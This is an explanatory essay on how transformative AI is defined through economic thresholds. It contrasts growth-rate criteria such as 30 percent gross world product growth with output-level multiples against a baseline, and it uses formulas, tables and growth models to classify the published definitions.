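# Growth-rate and output-level thresholds for defining transformative AI

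## Growth rates, output levels and how a jump shows up in yearly growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to classify possible AI systems by their impact and set aside debates such as whether a machine could have human-like consciousness. Older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" compare machines with people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that these terms all imply that the systems to worry about are human-like or very general in their abilities. Yet a system could lack many human abilities and still transform the world, for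 example by speeding up a few important sciences.

The comparison with a revolution leaves much to judgment, as Karnofsky admitted. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. This vagueness matters most to forecasters, who cannot date an event without some agreement on what would count as the event. Open Philanthropy, for example, wanted a working timeline for transformative AI to help it choose between causes. Statistical agencies already publish figures for economic output, so many people now define transformative AI by its effect on the economy.

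The usual number is gross world product, the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent times. There are two ways to build a threshold on it:

- A **rate threshold** is a criterion that output meets when it grows at or above a stated yearly rate, or a stated multiple of the past rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, for example, uses growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate, as his mark for "explosive growth".
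- A **level threshold** is a criterion that output or consumption meets when it reaches a stated multiple of a baseline. An example would be gross world product at ten times what it would have been without AI.

A "tenfold increase" can refer to an economy's growth rate or its output, which makes the two easy to confuse. If the growth rate rises tenfold, from 3 to 30 percent, the economy is only 26 percent larger after one year than it would otherwise have been. An economy whose output has risen tenfold may be growing no faster than before.

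### Three lines on a log-scale chart

The difference between growth rates and output levels is easier to see on a chart with years on the horizontal axis and output on a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies output by the same factor. An economy that grows at a constant rate appears as a straight line. The line's slope shows the growth rate, and its height at any date shows the level of output.

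*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, includes two charts of this kind. One shows gross domestic product per person in the United States since 1820, which follows a nearly straight line. The other shows gross world product per person since 1500, which curves upward, as different countries moved to industrial growth at different times.

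Three hypothetical output paths start from the same point. On the baseline path, output continues to grow at 3 percent a year, as it would have without the AI in question.

Suppose instead that AI lifts output to twice the baseline over ten years, after which growth falls back to 3 percent. The line climbs steeply for a decade and then runs parallel to the baseline, above it. Economists call this lasting shift a level effect. (A level effect can also be negative, which puts the line below the baseline.) The faster growth during the decade is transitional growth, which lasts only while output moves to the higher path. From the eleventh year on, yearly growth is the same as it would have been without AI, while output remains at double the baseline.

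A line that becomes and stays steeper shows a growth effect, a lasting change in the long-run growth rate. If AI raises long-run growth from 3 to 4 percent, output is only about 1 percent above the baseline after a year, but the gap keeps widening. The steeper line eventually overtakes any line parallel to the baseline, however high.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, draw the same distinction and cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1988 work for it. They describe a level effect as a "transitory" increase in output, although output stays higher after the extra growth ends. They also allow a growth effect to be either permanent or merely long-lasting, so the boundary between the two effects depends partly on the period observed. For example, a level effect that takes sixty years to complete would look like a growth effect in thirty years of data.

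The light bulb is an example of a level effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that it raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and that the boost faded once the market was saturated. Output per hour stayed permanently higher but went back to growing at the old rate. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such one-off inventions with two kinds that affect growth for much longer. General purpose technologies spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, while inventions in the method of invention make research more efficient. The paper finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs to both kinds, based largely on adoption surveys, examples of follow-on products and falling computing costs. This evidence gives a reason to expect a longer-lasting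 effect on growth than the light bulb had, but it does not measure how much faster productivity would grow or for how long.

In formal models, whether output follows a parallel line or a steeper one often depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, since extra left shoes are useless on their own. The plentiful input can drive growth on its own if the elasticity is above 1. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between labor and capital today at no more than 1, and they treat the central question about AI as whether it will raise that elasticity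 enough for capital to drive growth alone.

### From a jump to a yearly growth rate

A level effect has a size and a duration. Call the size the level multiple, J: output after the change divided by output on the baseline path at the same date. Call the duration the transition time, T: the number of years over which the level effect arrives. With a baseline growth rate g, average yearly growth during the transition is

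**average yearly growth = (1 + g) × J^(1/T) − 1**

If output today is Y, baseline output after T years is Y × (1 + g)^T, and the level effect multiplies this by J. The constant yearly factor that takes output from Y to J × Y × (1 + g)^T is the T-th root of J × (1 + g)^T, which equals (1 + g) × J^(1/T). Subtracting 1 gives the yearly growth rate. The jump arrives "evenly", meaning that the ratio of output to baseline rises by the same factor each year.

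A doubling over ten years means a yearly factor of 2^(1/10), or about 1.072. Multiplying this by 1.03 gives 1.104, or growth of 10.4 percent a year. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with g at 3 percent.

| Transition time (T) | Yearly growth if output doubles against baseline (J = 2) | Yearly growth if output rises tenfold against baseline (J = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18.3% | 63.2% |
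| 10 years | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| 20 years | 6.6% | 15.6% |
| 50 years | 4.4% | 7.9% |

Every entry in the right-hand column ends with an economy ten times the size it would have been, but only some entries meet a 30 percent growth threshold. A tenfold jump over five years easily exceeds the threshold, the same jump over ten years misses it by a fraction of a percentage point, and over fifty years it falls far short. A doubling over fifty years would hardly stand out, because growth of 4.4 percent is within the range that many national economies have seen without AI.

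Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even if AI has no long-run growth effect, a fast enough change in the level of gross world product could push growth past the explosive threshold for a while, though the same change could also be too slow for growth ever to become explosive. In one of their illustrative calculations, automation raises output a hundredfold, and they judge that explosive growth is then likely unless the rise takes much longer than a decade. Assuming 3 percent baseline growth, the formula gives a cutoff of just under twenty years for that case.

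Small jumps in output can also cross a growth-rate threshold if they are sudden. If output normally grows 3 percent a year, a one-off gain of about 26 percent (1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.26) is enough to produce 30 percent growth in a single year. That gain would meet a criterion of one year at 30 percent, while a tenfold gain spread over half a century would not. Recovery from a disaster is an even more awkward case, since an economy that loses 30 percent of its output and regains it the next year grows by 43 percent in that year. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such recoveries by requiring gross world product to exceed 130 percent of its highest previous value.

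The formula gives an average, but growth is unlikely to be even during a real transition. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose that half of the tenfold rise over twenty years, measured on the log scale, happens within five years in the middle. Growth averages 15.6 percent a year over the whole period, but it is 29.7 percent in those five years and about 11 percent in the other fifteen. A transition that averages barely half the explosive rate can therefore reach that rate at its peak, and whether it meets the threshold depends on whether the threshold applies to a single year or to a longer average.

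The same arithmetic applies to more modest forecasts. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) drew three paths for productivity over twenty years. Their baseline grows at 1.5 percent a year, following a projection by the United States Congressional Budget Office. The "Level" path adds a gain of 18 percent, spread over the first ten years, and then returns to baseline growth. The "Level+Growth" path includes the same gain plus an extra percentage point of growth every year, because AI also speeds up innovation. Productivity on the "Level" path therefore grows by about 3.2 percent a year in the first decade, more than double the baseline rate. A reader of the yearly figures could easily mistake this for a lasting rise in growth, although the long-run rate is unchanged. The "Level+Growth" path grows by about 4.2 percent a year over the same decade. The economists note that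 the two paths are barely distinguishable at first and diverge only through compounding, with output nearly doubled after twenty years on the higher path. The figures are illustrative assumptions, so the chart shows what each path would look like but is not evidence about which one AI will produce.

Productivity in that example means output per hour of work. Economists also use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. RAND, a research organization, describes growth in total factor productivity as the output growth left unexplained after counting increases in labor hours and the capital stock. The same jump formula applies to total factor productivity, but it need not jump by as much as output does. If firms double output by using twice as many machines and workers, gross world product doubles but total factor productivity doesn't change.

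### From a yearly growth rate to a level

It is often useful to run the calculation the other way and to ask how long a given growth rate takes to produce a given level multiple. If output grows at a rate r while the baseline grows at g, the ratio between them rises by a factor of (1 + r)/(1 + g) each year. The time it takes to reach a multiple J is therefore

**T = ln J / ln((1 + r)/(1 + g))**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The baseline in this table again grows at 3 percent.

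| Yearly growth (r) | Years to reach twice the baseline | Years to reach ten times the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 72 | 238 |
| 6% | 24 | 80 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 35 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 15 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 9.9 |

Output growing at 30 percent a year reaches ten times the baseline in a little under ten years. By then it is more than thirteen times its starting value, because the baseline has itself risen by about a third. At 4 percent growth, output takes about 238 years to reach ten times the baseline. A permanent rise from 3 to 4 percent is a growth effect, and an economist would regard it as a major event, but it would not meet a tenfold level threshold within the lifetime of anyone alive when it began.

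A rate threshold therefore has to include how long the rate must hold. At 30 percent growth, output reaches double the baseline after three years and slightly more than ten times the baseline after ten, while a single year makes very little difference. A definition that gives no duration leaves open which of these outcomes it describes.

### Why a level threshold needs a baseline path

Ordinary growth will cross any fixed level of output if it continues long enough. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years and grows tenfold in about 78. A threshold such as "gross world product at ten times its 2025 value" would then be met around 2103 even if AI had no effect on growth, so it measures the passage of time as well as the effect of AI.

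The remedy is to compare output with the baseline path at the same date, as the level multiple J does. The threshold then rises with the baseline. Baseline growth alone would raise output about tenfold in 78 years, so an economy at that date would need to produce about a hundred times today's output to reach ten times its baseline.

Nobody can observe the baseline path once AI has spread through the economy. Statistical agencies can report only what happened, so output without AI has to be estimated, and history does not settle which growth rate to project. Davidson points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while gross world product has accelerated over the last 10,000. Trammell and Korinek warn that near-constant growth has held for particular countries over a particular period and may mislead as a guide to the future. People who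 extend the trend of the last century will draw a different baseline from those who extend the trend of the last ten millennia, and the two groups could disagree about whether AI had multiplied output even when using the same output figures. A usable level threshold therefore has to state its baseline growth rate in advance.

The choice of baseline matters more when the transition is slow. Suppose output reaches ten times today's value in ten years. That is about 8.2 times the level expected under 2 percent baseline growth and about 6.8 times the level expected under 4 percent, so people using either baseline would agree that the change was enormous. If the same tenfold rise takes fifty years, the multiple is about 3.7 on the lower baseline and only 1.4 on the higher one. A level threshold is therefore hardest to judge for slow transitions, which are also where a rate threshold is most likely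 to miss a large change.

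## Which kind of threshold existing definitions use

Few authors say whether their definition of transformative AI is a rate threshold or a level threshold, and some definitions are neither. Four questions help to classify any of them:

- Is the criterion a rate, a level or a mechanism? A mechanism criterion concerns what AI can do or how it changes production, such as whether machines can replace workers. It sets no minimum for growth or output.
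- Which quantity does it use? Gross world product, total factor productivity and the share of tasks that machines perform can move by very different amounts in the same years.
- What is the baseline? It might be a historical average, the highest output so far, or an estimate of the economy without AI.
- Must the change last? One exceptional year can meet some thresholds, while others need a lasting change.

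If a definition leaves some of these unspecified, forecasters who use it could expect the same future and still give different dates for transformative AI. Such a definition may still be good enough for conversation.

### Comparisons with past revolutions

Karnofsky defines transformative AI in terms of "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", as quoted in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. He names no economic quantity and no minimum size. The comparison also does not settle whether to look at growth or output, because the industrial revolution eventually raised both.

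In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal say that Karnofsky's definition requires the transition to take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but his quoted words contain no such condition. A tenfold rise in output relative to the baseline adds about 1.2 percentage points to yearly growth if it takes two centuries, and about 12 if it takes twenty years. Both cases would qualify on scale alone, but the speed condition would exclude the slower one.

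The same three economists and Tom Cunningham organized a public statement in July 2026 called "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that sixteen Nobel laureates were among the economists and AI researchers who released it. The signatories warn of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Forbes, 2026). They make separate claims about size and speed but give no number for either. They were warning about what AI could do, so they had no need to define a threshold.

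*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* lists three other early definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe (2018) wrote of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", a definition that does not specify how much change is radical. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) compared AI's "long-term impacts" with those of the industrial revolution, so a brief boom would presumably not count. Horowitz (2018) described AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition concerns only capability, so a system could meet it without any visible effect on the economy.

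To reduce the ambiguity, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who wrote that paper, divide transformative AI into three levels. (The word "level" in their scheme means a grade of social change and has nothing to do with the level of output.) All three grades require the potential for "practically irreversible change":

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare.
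- Transformative AI could bring change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society", as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI could also cause "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or reverse social trends that had seemed irreversible. This is the grade that they equate with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

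Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to their "radically transformative AI". A system as important as electricity would be transformative under their scheme but not under his. They chose the lower threshold because many people think that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible, and a weaker term lets those people discuss large effects that might come sooner.

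The scheme is unusually explicit that the change must last. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. The condition applies to the change in society, so a change in the level of output can meet it even if growth does not stay high.

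Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use economic data mainly as supporting evidence in their scheme. They treat "a pervasive increase in economic productivity" as a key indicator of the middle grade but set no minimum size for the increase. They also define all three grades by AI's potential, so a system could qualify before it is in wide enough use to affect output.

### Growth-rate thresholds

Authors who turn the comparison with the industrial revolution into a growth rate give the clearest numbers. Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year for gross world product, which directly answers the first three questions. As Erdil and Besiroglu report it, the definition doesn't require that growth to last a minimum number of years.

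Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth in two ways that do not quite match. They describe it as growth "an order of magnitude greater than what is typical in today's frontier economies", but their numerical threshold is gross world product "exceeding 130% of its maximum value over all previous years". Frontier economies, the rich countries closest to the limits of current technology, usually grow more slowly than the world as a whole. If they grow by 2 percent a year, ten times their rate is 20 percent, well short of the 30 percent growth over the previous peak that the numerical threshold requires. The numerical threshold is more specific, so it is the better test of whether growth has become explosive.

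Using the highest previous output as the baseline also makes the criterion stricter after a slump. If output falls by 20 percent, it must grow by more than 62.5 percent the following year to qualify. In an economy that has not shrunk, the criterion is growth above 30 percent.

Because one such year is enough, Erdil and Besiroglu can count a fast level effect as explosive growth. Both worked at the research organization Epoch AI, whose summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, describes how long any acceleration would last as an open question.

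They define output more carefully than most. They use the figures that statistical agencies would produce if they worked under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, included new kinds of products, and collected data often enough. During very fast change, much of the gain might come from products that did not exist a few years earlier, so an agency that left these out could report growth below 30 percent when actual growth was above it.

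"Explosive growth" also has a second meaning. Erdil and Besiroglu note that Trammell and Korinek's 2020 review used it for growth rates that rise without bound, or for output that approaches infinity in finite time. Steady growth of 35 percent a year would be explosive by Davidson's definition but not by this one. Growth that starts at 3 percent and rises without bound would meet the 2020 definition from the start, though it might take decades to reach Davidson's threshold of 30 percent.

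*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a lower multiple and a different quantity. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary, the paper defines AI as transformative if it raises growth in total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". The summary gives no minimum duration for the faster growth. It lists several possible causes, including new goods, much more abundant cognitive labor, and new kinds of organization. AI would meet the definition if any of these raised growth enough.

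"At least 3 to 5 times" is an awkward threshold because it is a range. If total factor productivity has historically grown by 1 percent a year, ten years at three times that rate would leave it about 22 percent above where 1 percent growth would have put it. Ten years at five times the rate would leave it about 47 percent above. Anyone who adopts this definition would have to pick one multiple and specify which country's average to use and over which years.

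The 2024 draft of the agenda was more cautious about numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed a broad set of indicators, from computing power and energy use to wages, interest rates and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers). They expected no single indicator to have a threshold that sharply marks the arrival of transformative AI, and they mentioned 30 percent output growth only as a metric that others had suggested. Using many indicators would make one odd statistic less likely to mislead researchers, though a single number is easier to check.

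"Transformative" can also refer to much smaller changes. In 2016 the consulting firm Accenture concluded that AI could double annual growth rates in twelve developed economies by 2035. Accenture's *Why AI is the Future of Growth* describes AI as part of "a transformative set of technologies". Doubling a growth rate of 3 percent gives 6 percent, a fifth of Davidson's threshold. Accenture's press release (2016) also forecasts a gain in labor productivity of up to 40 percent, which is a change in level. Spread evenly from 2016 to 2035, that gain would add about 1.8 percent a year. Accenture was describing a business opportunity and did not formally define the term, but someone who reads both literatures could easily assume that they forecast the same thing.

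### Definitions by mechanism or capability

Trammell and Korinek, in the September 2025 revision of their review, define transformative AI without any number for growth. It is AI that makes capital "a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own". Their simplest example is an economy in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

**output = A × capital + B × labor**

Here A is the output of each machine and B is the output of each worker. Since machines can make more machines, A is also the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 1 and the economy reinvests 35 percent of its output. Once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows by about 35 percent a year (ignoring wear), and output grows at almost the same rate.

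This economy passes Davidson's threshold, but its total factor productivity does not grow, because A and B are constant and all the extra output comes from extra machines. A threshold based on total factor productivity would therefore miss this dramatic transformation. Conversely, AI that produced a stream of better drugs and management methods might raise productivity growth fivefold but fail Trammell and Korinek's test because the economy still depended on human labor.

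They expect a "radical acceleration" of growth to follow under almost any standard assumptions, but this is a prediction, not part of their definition of transformative AI. They say growth could remain slow if people save almost nothing or if each machine produces very little. A fixed natural resource with no substitute would also eventually limit output, though they think this is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. An economy could therefore have transformative AI by their definition without ever reaching a growth-rate threshold.

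Under this definition, transformative AI could arrive in a year with no notable advance in AI. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines have not improved. Capital could then begin to drive growth.

The 2025 definition replaced one based on outcomes. In the abstract of the October 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek called AI potentially transformative because it might "break one or both of these stylized facts", namely the fairly stable growth of output per person in industrialized countries and the stable labor share. A collapse in the labor share would have been enough, even with growth unchanged. The review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In its abstract, Trammell and Korinek again predict that full automation of production would lead to faster growth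 and a lower labor share. The abstract gives no sign that the definition changed again.

Under the stricter criterion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI must allow "unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans", which would fully automate human labor "if implemented". Those last two words make this a test of capability, so AI could qualify before employers adopt it. The paper suggests that output growth might then approach the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. As with Trammell and Korinek, fast growth is an expected result rather than a condition.

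Full automation is harder to achieve than the substitution that Trammell and Korinek have in mind. Their review cites a conjecture by Korinek that people may stay in demand for services such as childcare, sports and religious ceremonies, where customers value a human provider. If customers consider a nanny better because she is human, machines do not perform *every* valuable task better than people, but capital could still drive growth in the rest of the economy.

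Other definitions set the threshold as a share of tasks that AI can do. In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the investor Vinod Khosla's proposal to look for AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. They note that such measures are weak because the set of human tasks changes as machines take over old ones. They estimate that machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the tasks people performed in 1800. People moved on to other work, so a new 80 percent could be counted from those tasks. A task-share definition therefore needs a fixed list of tasks from a stated year.

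Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have also used a capability description. In September 2025 they asked the contributors to a conference to assume that transformative AI exists. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* gives as one description a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They explain it as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster. A capability description suits a conference where economists were to work out the effects of AI, because defining transformative AI by its effect on growth would have settled part of the answer in advance.

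### The missing level thresholds

None of these definitions requires output, consumption or income per person to reach a stated multiple of a baseline. They are a selection of prominent definitions, so others may use explicit level thresholds. The sources do not explain why these definitions lack them. One plausible reason is that nobody can observe the baseline path.

Economists do compare output levels when a model estimates the economy's path without AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate the economy's path with and without AI up to 2030. In their "extreme" scenario, gross domestic product in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15 percent a year. They describe the effects of AI in this scenario as transformative, but the 32 percent is a result of their assumptions, and they do not propose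 it as the minimum for transformative AI.

The 2024 draft does give an explicit multiple in describing a test by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the draft's version, an AI system would have to turn $10,000 into $1 million within a set time, a hundredfold increase. Suleyman's own 2023 article in MIT Technology Review starts from $100,000, so the increase is tenfold. Both multiples apply to one investor's money, so a system could pass by winning business from competitors without increasing what the economy produces.

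The table gives each definition's answers to the four questions. "Not stated" means that the definition's wording, as given above, leaves the matter open.

| Definition | Rate, level or mechanism | Quantity | Baseline | Must the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2016) | Not stated | Not stated | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Not stated |
| Dafoe (2018) | Not stated | Welfare, wealth or power | Not stated | Not stated |
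| Horowitz (2018) | Mechanism (capability) | Range of tasks | Narrow AI and superintelligence | Not stated |
| Zhang and Dafoe (2019) | Not stated | Not stated | Industrial revolution | Yes, "long-term impacts" |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Not stated | Change in one domain | Effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Yes, practically irreversible |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Not stated; higher productivity is an indicator | Most important aspects of life | Effects of electricity and the combustion engine | Yes, practically irreversible |
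| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Not stated | Measures of progress and well-being | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Yes, practically irreversible |
| Davidson (2021) | Rate, above 30% a year | Gross world product | Recent growth, about 3% a year | Not stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Rate, above 30% in a year | Gross world product | Highest previous value | No, one year is enough |
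| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), as Wladawsky-Berger summarizes them | Rate, at least 3 to 5 times | Total factor productivity | Historical averages | Not stated |
| Accenture (informal use) | Rate, doubled | Economic growth in 12 developed economies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trammell and Korinek, 2023 version | Rate, or a change in the labor share | Output per person; labor share | Their long stability | Implied, as a break in a long-run pattern |
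| Trammell and Korinek, 2025 revision | Mechanism | How well capital can replace labor | None needed | Not stated |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Mechanism (capability) | All economically valuable tasks | Human performance | Not stated |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Mechanism (capability) | Cognitive ability and speed | The brightest people | Not stated |
| Khosla, in the draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Mechanism (capability) | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | Human tasks, year not stated | Not stated |
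| Suleyman's test, as the draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues describes it | Mechanism (capability), tested by a hundredfold gain | One sum of money | $10,000 at the start | Not stated |

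## Telling from a growth model whether AI changes the rate or the level

A growth model links output to capital, labor and technology through a few equations. Economists can change one part of the model to represent AI and work out whether output moves to a higher parallel path or keeps growing faster. Trammell and Korinek did this for many published models. The February 2023 version of their review includes a table of 25 scenarios, with a symbol for AI's long-run effect on output in each.

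| Symbol | Long-run effect of AI on output | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | No change in level or growth rate | 2 | Machines can do all human work, but land runs short and nothing can replace it |
| + | Higher level, same growth rate | 1 | Robots replace workers, but making robots still takes people |
| − | Lower level, same growth rate | 1 | Robots push down wages, so young workers invest less |
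| ++ | Higher growth rate | 11 | Capital becomes a good substitute for labor |
| −− | Lower growth rate | 1 | AI makes inventions easier to copy, which weakens the incentive to invent |
| I | Growth rate rises without limit | 5 | Capital is a good substitute for labor and also keeps improving |
| II | Output becomes infinite at a finite date | 4 | Each advance in technology speeds up the next by so much that growth runs away |

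Types I and II are "growth explosions". In a Type II explosion, technology might double in one year, then in six months, then in three, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Trammell and Korinek accept that this is physically impossible. They include it because growth might follow such a path until land, energy or some other limit slows it.

Only one of the 25 scenarios is a pure upward level effect, but Trammell and Korinek were collecting transformative scenarios and left some level effects out of the table, so the count doesn't mean that such effects are rare. For example, they say a one-time gain in researchers' productivity would put the economy on a higher path with the same growth rate, and they do not count this as transformative. Someone who prefers a level threshold might well disagree.

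The symbols also changed between versions. In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek use "+" for a higher long-run growth rate, which was "++" in 2023, so the meaning of a "+" quoted from the review depends on the version. They use "D" for growth whose rate grows exponentially and "H" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. The new table has no symbol for a pure level effect.

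### The same robots can raise a ceiling or sustain growth

The single "+" in the 2023 table comes from a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray. In the model, population is fixed and technology does not improve. Without robots, output would eventually stop growing, because extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. Robots can replace those people, but making robots takes capital and labor.

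Suppose one worker with plenty of equipment can make enough robots to do the work of three people elsewhere in the economy. The model treats robots as a service that firms use up as they buy it, so robots do not accumulate over the years. If every worker moves into robot-making, the economy has three times as much labor as before. Output rises to three times its old ceiling and then stops growing again, so this is a level effect with a level multiple of 3.

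Whether growth stops there depends on how well robots can make other robots. If a robot does 30 percent of a person's work in robot-making, each robot produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones. Making robots this way uses up more robots than it produces, so nobody does it, and the ceiling stays the same. If a robot does 40 percent of a person's work, each one produces 1.2 new ones. The robot workforce can then grow with the capital stock without more people, and output keeps growing at a rate proportional to the saving rate. This case appears as "++" in the table.

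A modest difference in one parameter therefore determines whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect. Early output figures would not show which is happening. In both cases people make the first robots, since using robots to make robots becomes worthwhile only once capital is plentiful.

### When capital can replace labor

Most of the models in the review depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The standard way to write such a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

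**Y = [(A × K)^ρ + (B × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and ε is the elasticity of substitution. A and B measure how productive capital and labor are. Capital and labor are complements when ε is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output, and substitutes when ε is above 1, so the plentiful one can drive growth.

Call the share of output that people save s. If capital is the input that matters, output grows at a rate of s × A, as in the earlier example of machines that make more machines. If labor is the input that matters, output grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Call that rate g_B. With a fixed number of workers and constant A, long-run growth is:

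- the **smaller** of s × A and g_B if capital and labor are complements
- the **larger** of s × A and g_B if they are substitutes.

Suppose that people save 24 percent of output, that a unit of capital produces a third of its cost each year, and that workers become 2 percent more productive each year. Then s × A is 8 percent and g_B is 2 percent. The economy grows by 2 percent a year as long as capital and labor are complements. If AI turns them into substitutes, long-run growth rises to 8 percent, even if neither machines nor workers improve any faster.

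This is clearly a growth effect, but growth rises fourfold rather than tenfold. The size of the effect also depends on the 2023 review's simplifying assumption that capital does not wear out. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, it can drive growth of only 3 percent, barely above the old rate. To reach 20 percent a year, ten times the old rate, a machine would have to produce output worth its own cost in a little under a year, compared with three years in this example. The table would show "++" in all of these cases.

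A Type I explosion follows if capital also keeps improving. If we again ignore wear and A doubles every ten years, growth rises from 8 percent to 16 percent after ten years and 32 percent after twenty. If A improves by only 1 percent a year, growth takes more than 130 years to reach 30 percent. Both economies are marked "I" in the table, but only the first would matter to a forecast of the next few decades.

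If capital and labor remain complements, better machines cannot raise long-run growth on their own, because output is still limited by what workers can do. AI could still raise growth by continually taking over tasks from workers. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which production needs many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, capital is plentiful, and AI takes over half of the tasks that still need people. Workers move to the other half, which doubles the labor on each task, and only half as many tasks now limit output. Output rises about fourfold and then stops rising.

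A one-time batch of automation changes the level of output, while a steady stream of it changes the growth rate. If AI takes over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, output per person grows by about 2 percent a year for as long as this continues. It therefore helps to check whether a model treats automation as a single event or as a process that never ends.

### Land and the tenfold threshold

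Even an economy run entirely by machines would need land and other natural resources, and saving cannot increase their supply. Trammell and Korinek add land to their model in Cobb-Douglas form, meaning the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs is 1. Each input then receives a fixed share of income, and a 1 percent increase in an input raises output by that share of 1 percent.

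Suppose that machines have replaced labor, so that capital and land are the only inputs that matter. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. Output growth is therefore technology growth plus capital's share of output growth:

**growth = technology growth + (1 − land share) × growth**

which rearranges to

**growth = technology growth / land share**

Technology growth here means growth in total factor productivity. The same formula works for today's economy, except that labor is in fixed supply as well as land, because the model holds population constant. Capital receives about a third of income, which leaves two-thirds for labor and land, so growth is technology growth divided by two-thirds, or 1.5 times technology growth. If machines replace labor and the land share is 5 percent, growth is 20 times technology growth, about 13 times the old rate.

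The next table repeats the calculation for other land shares. The last column is based on an assumed output growth rate of 2 percent a year before machines replace labor.

| Land share | Long-run growth compared with today | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 times | 67% |
| 5% | 13 times | 27% |
| 6.7% | 10 times | 20% |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 13% |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 6.7% |

Growth easily passes a tenfold threshold with a land share of 5 percent but falls well short with a share of 10 percent. The cutoff is 6.7 percent, so a forecaster's answer can depend entirely on a parameter that nobody can measure in advance. The answer also depends on whether the threshold is a multiple or a fixed rate. At a land share of 5 percent, growth rises more than tenfold but is still below Davidson's 30 percent.

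Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today and that this share has not noticeably risen. The low share supports a large increase in growth, but the estimate describes an economy in which labor is still the main limit. The share might rise once land is scarce relative to machines. "Land" can also stand for anything else in fixed supply, including particular human skills. If people kept spending 5 percent of their income on human carers, athletes and priests, in addition to 5 percent on land, the fixed share would be 10 percent and growth would rise 6.7-fold.

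The formula also depends on technology continuing to improve. If technology growth is zero, long-run growth is zero at any land share, and replacing labor with machines then raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

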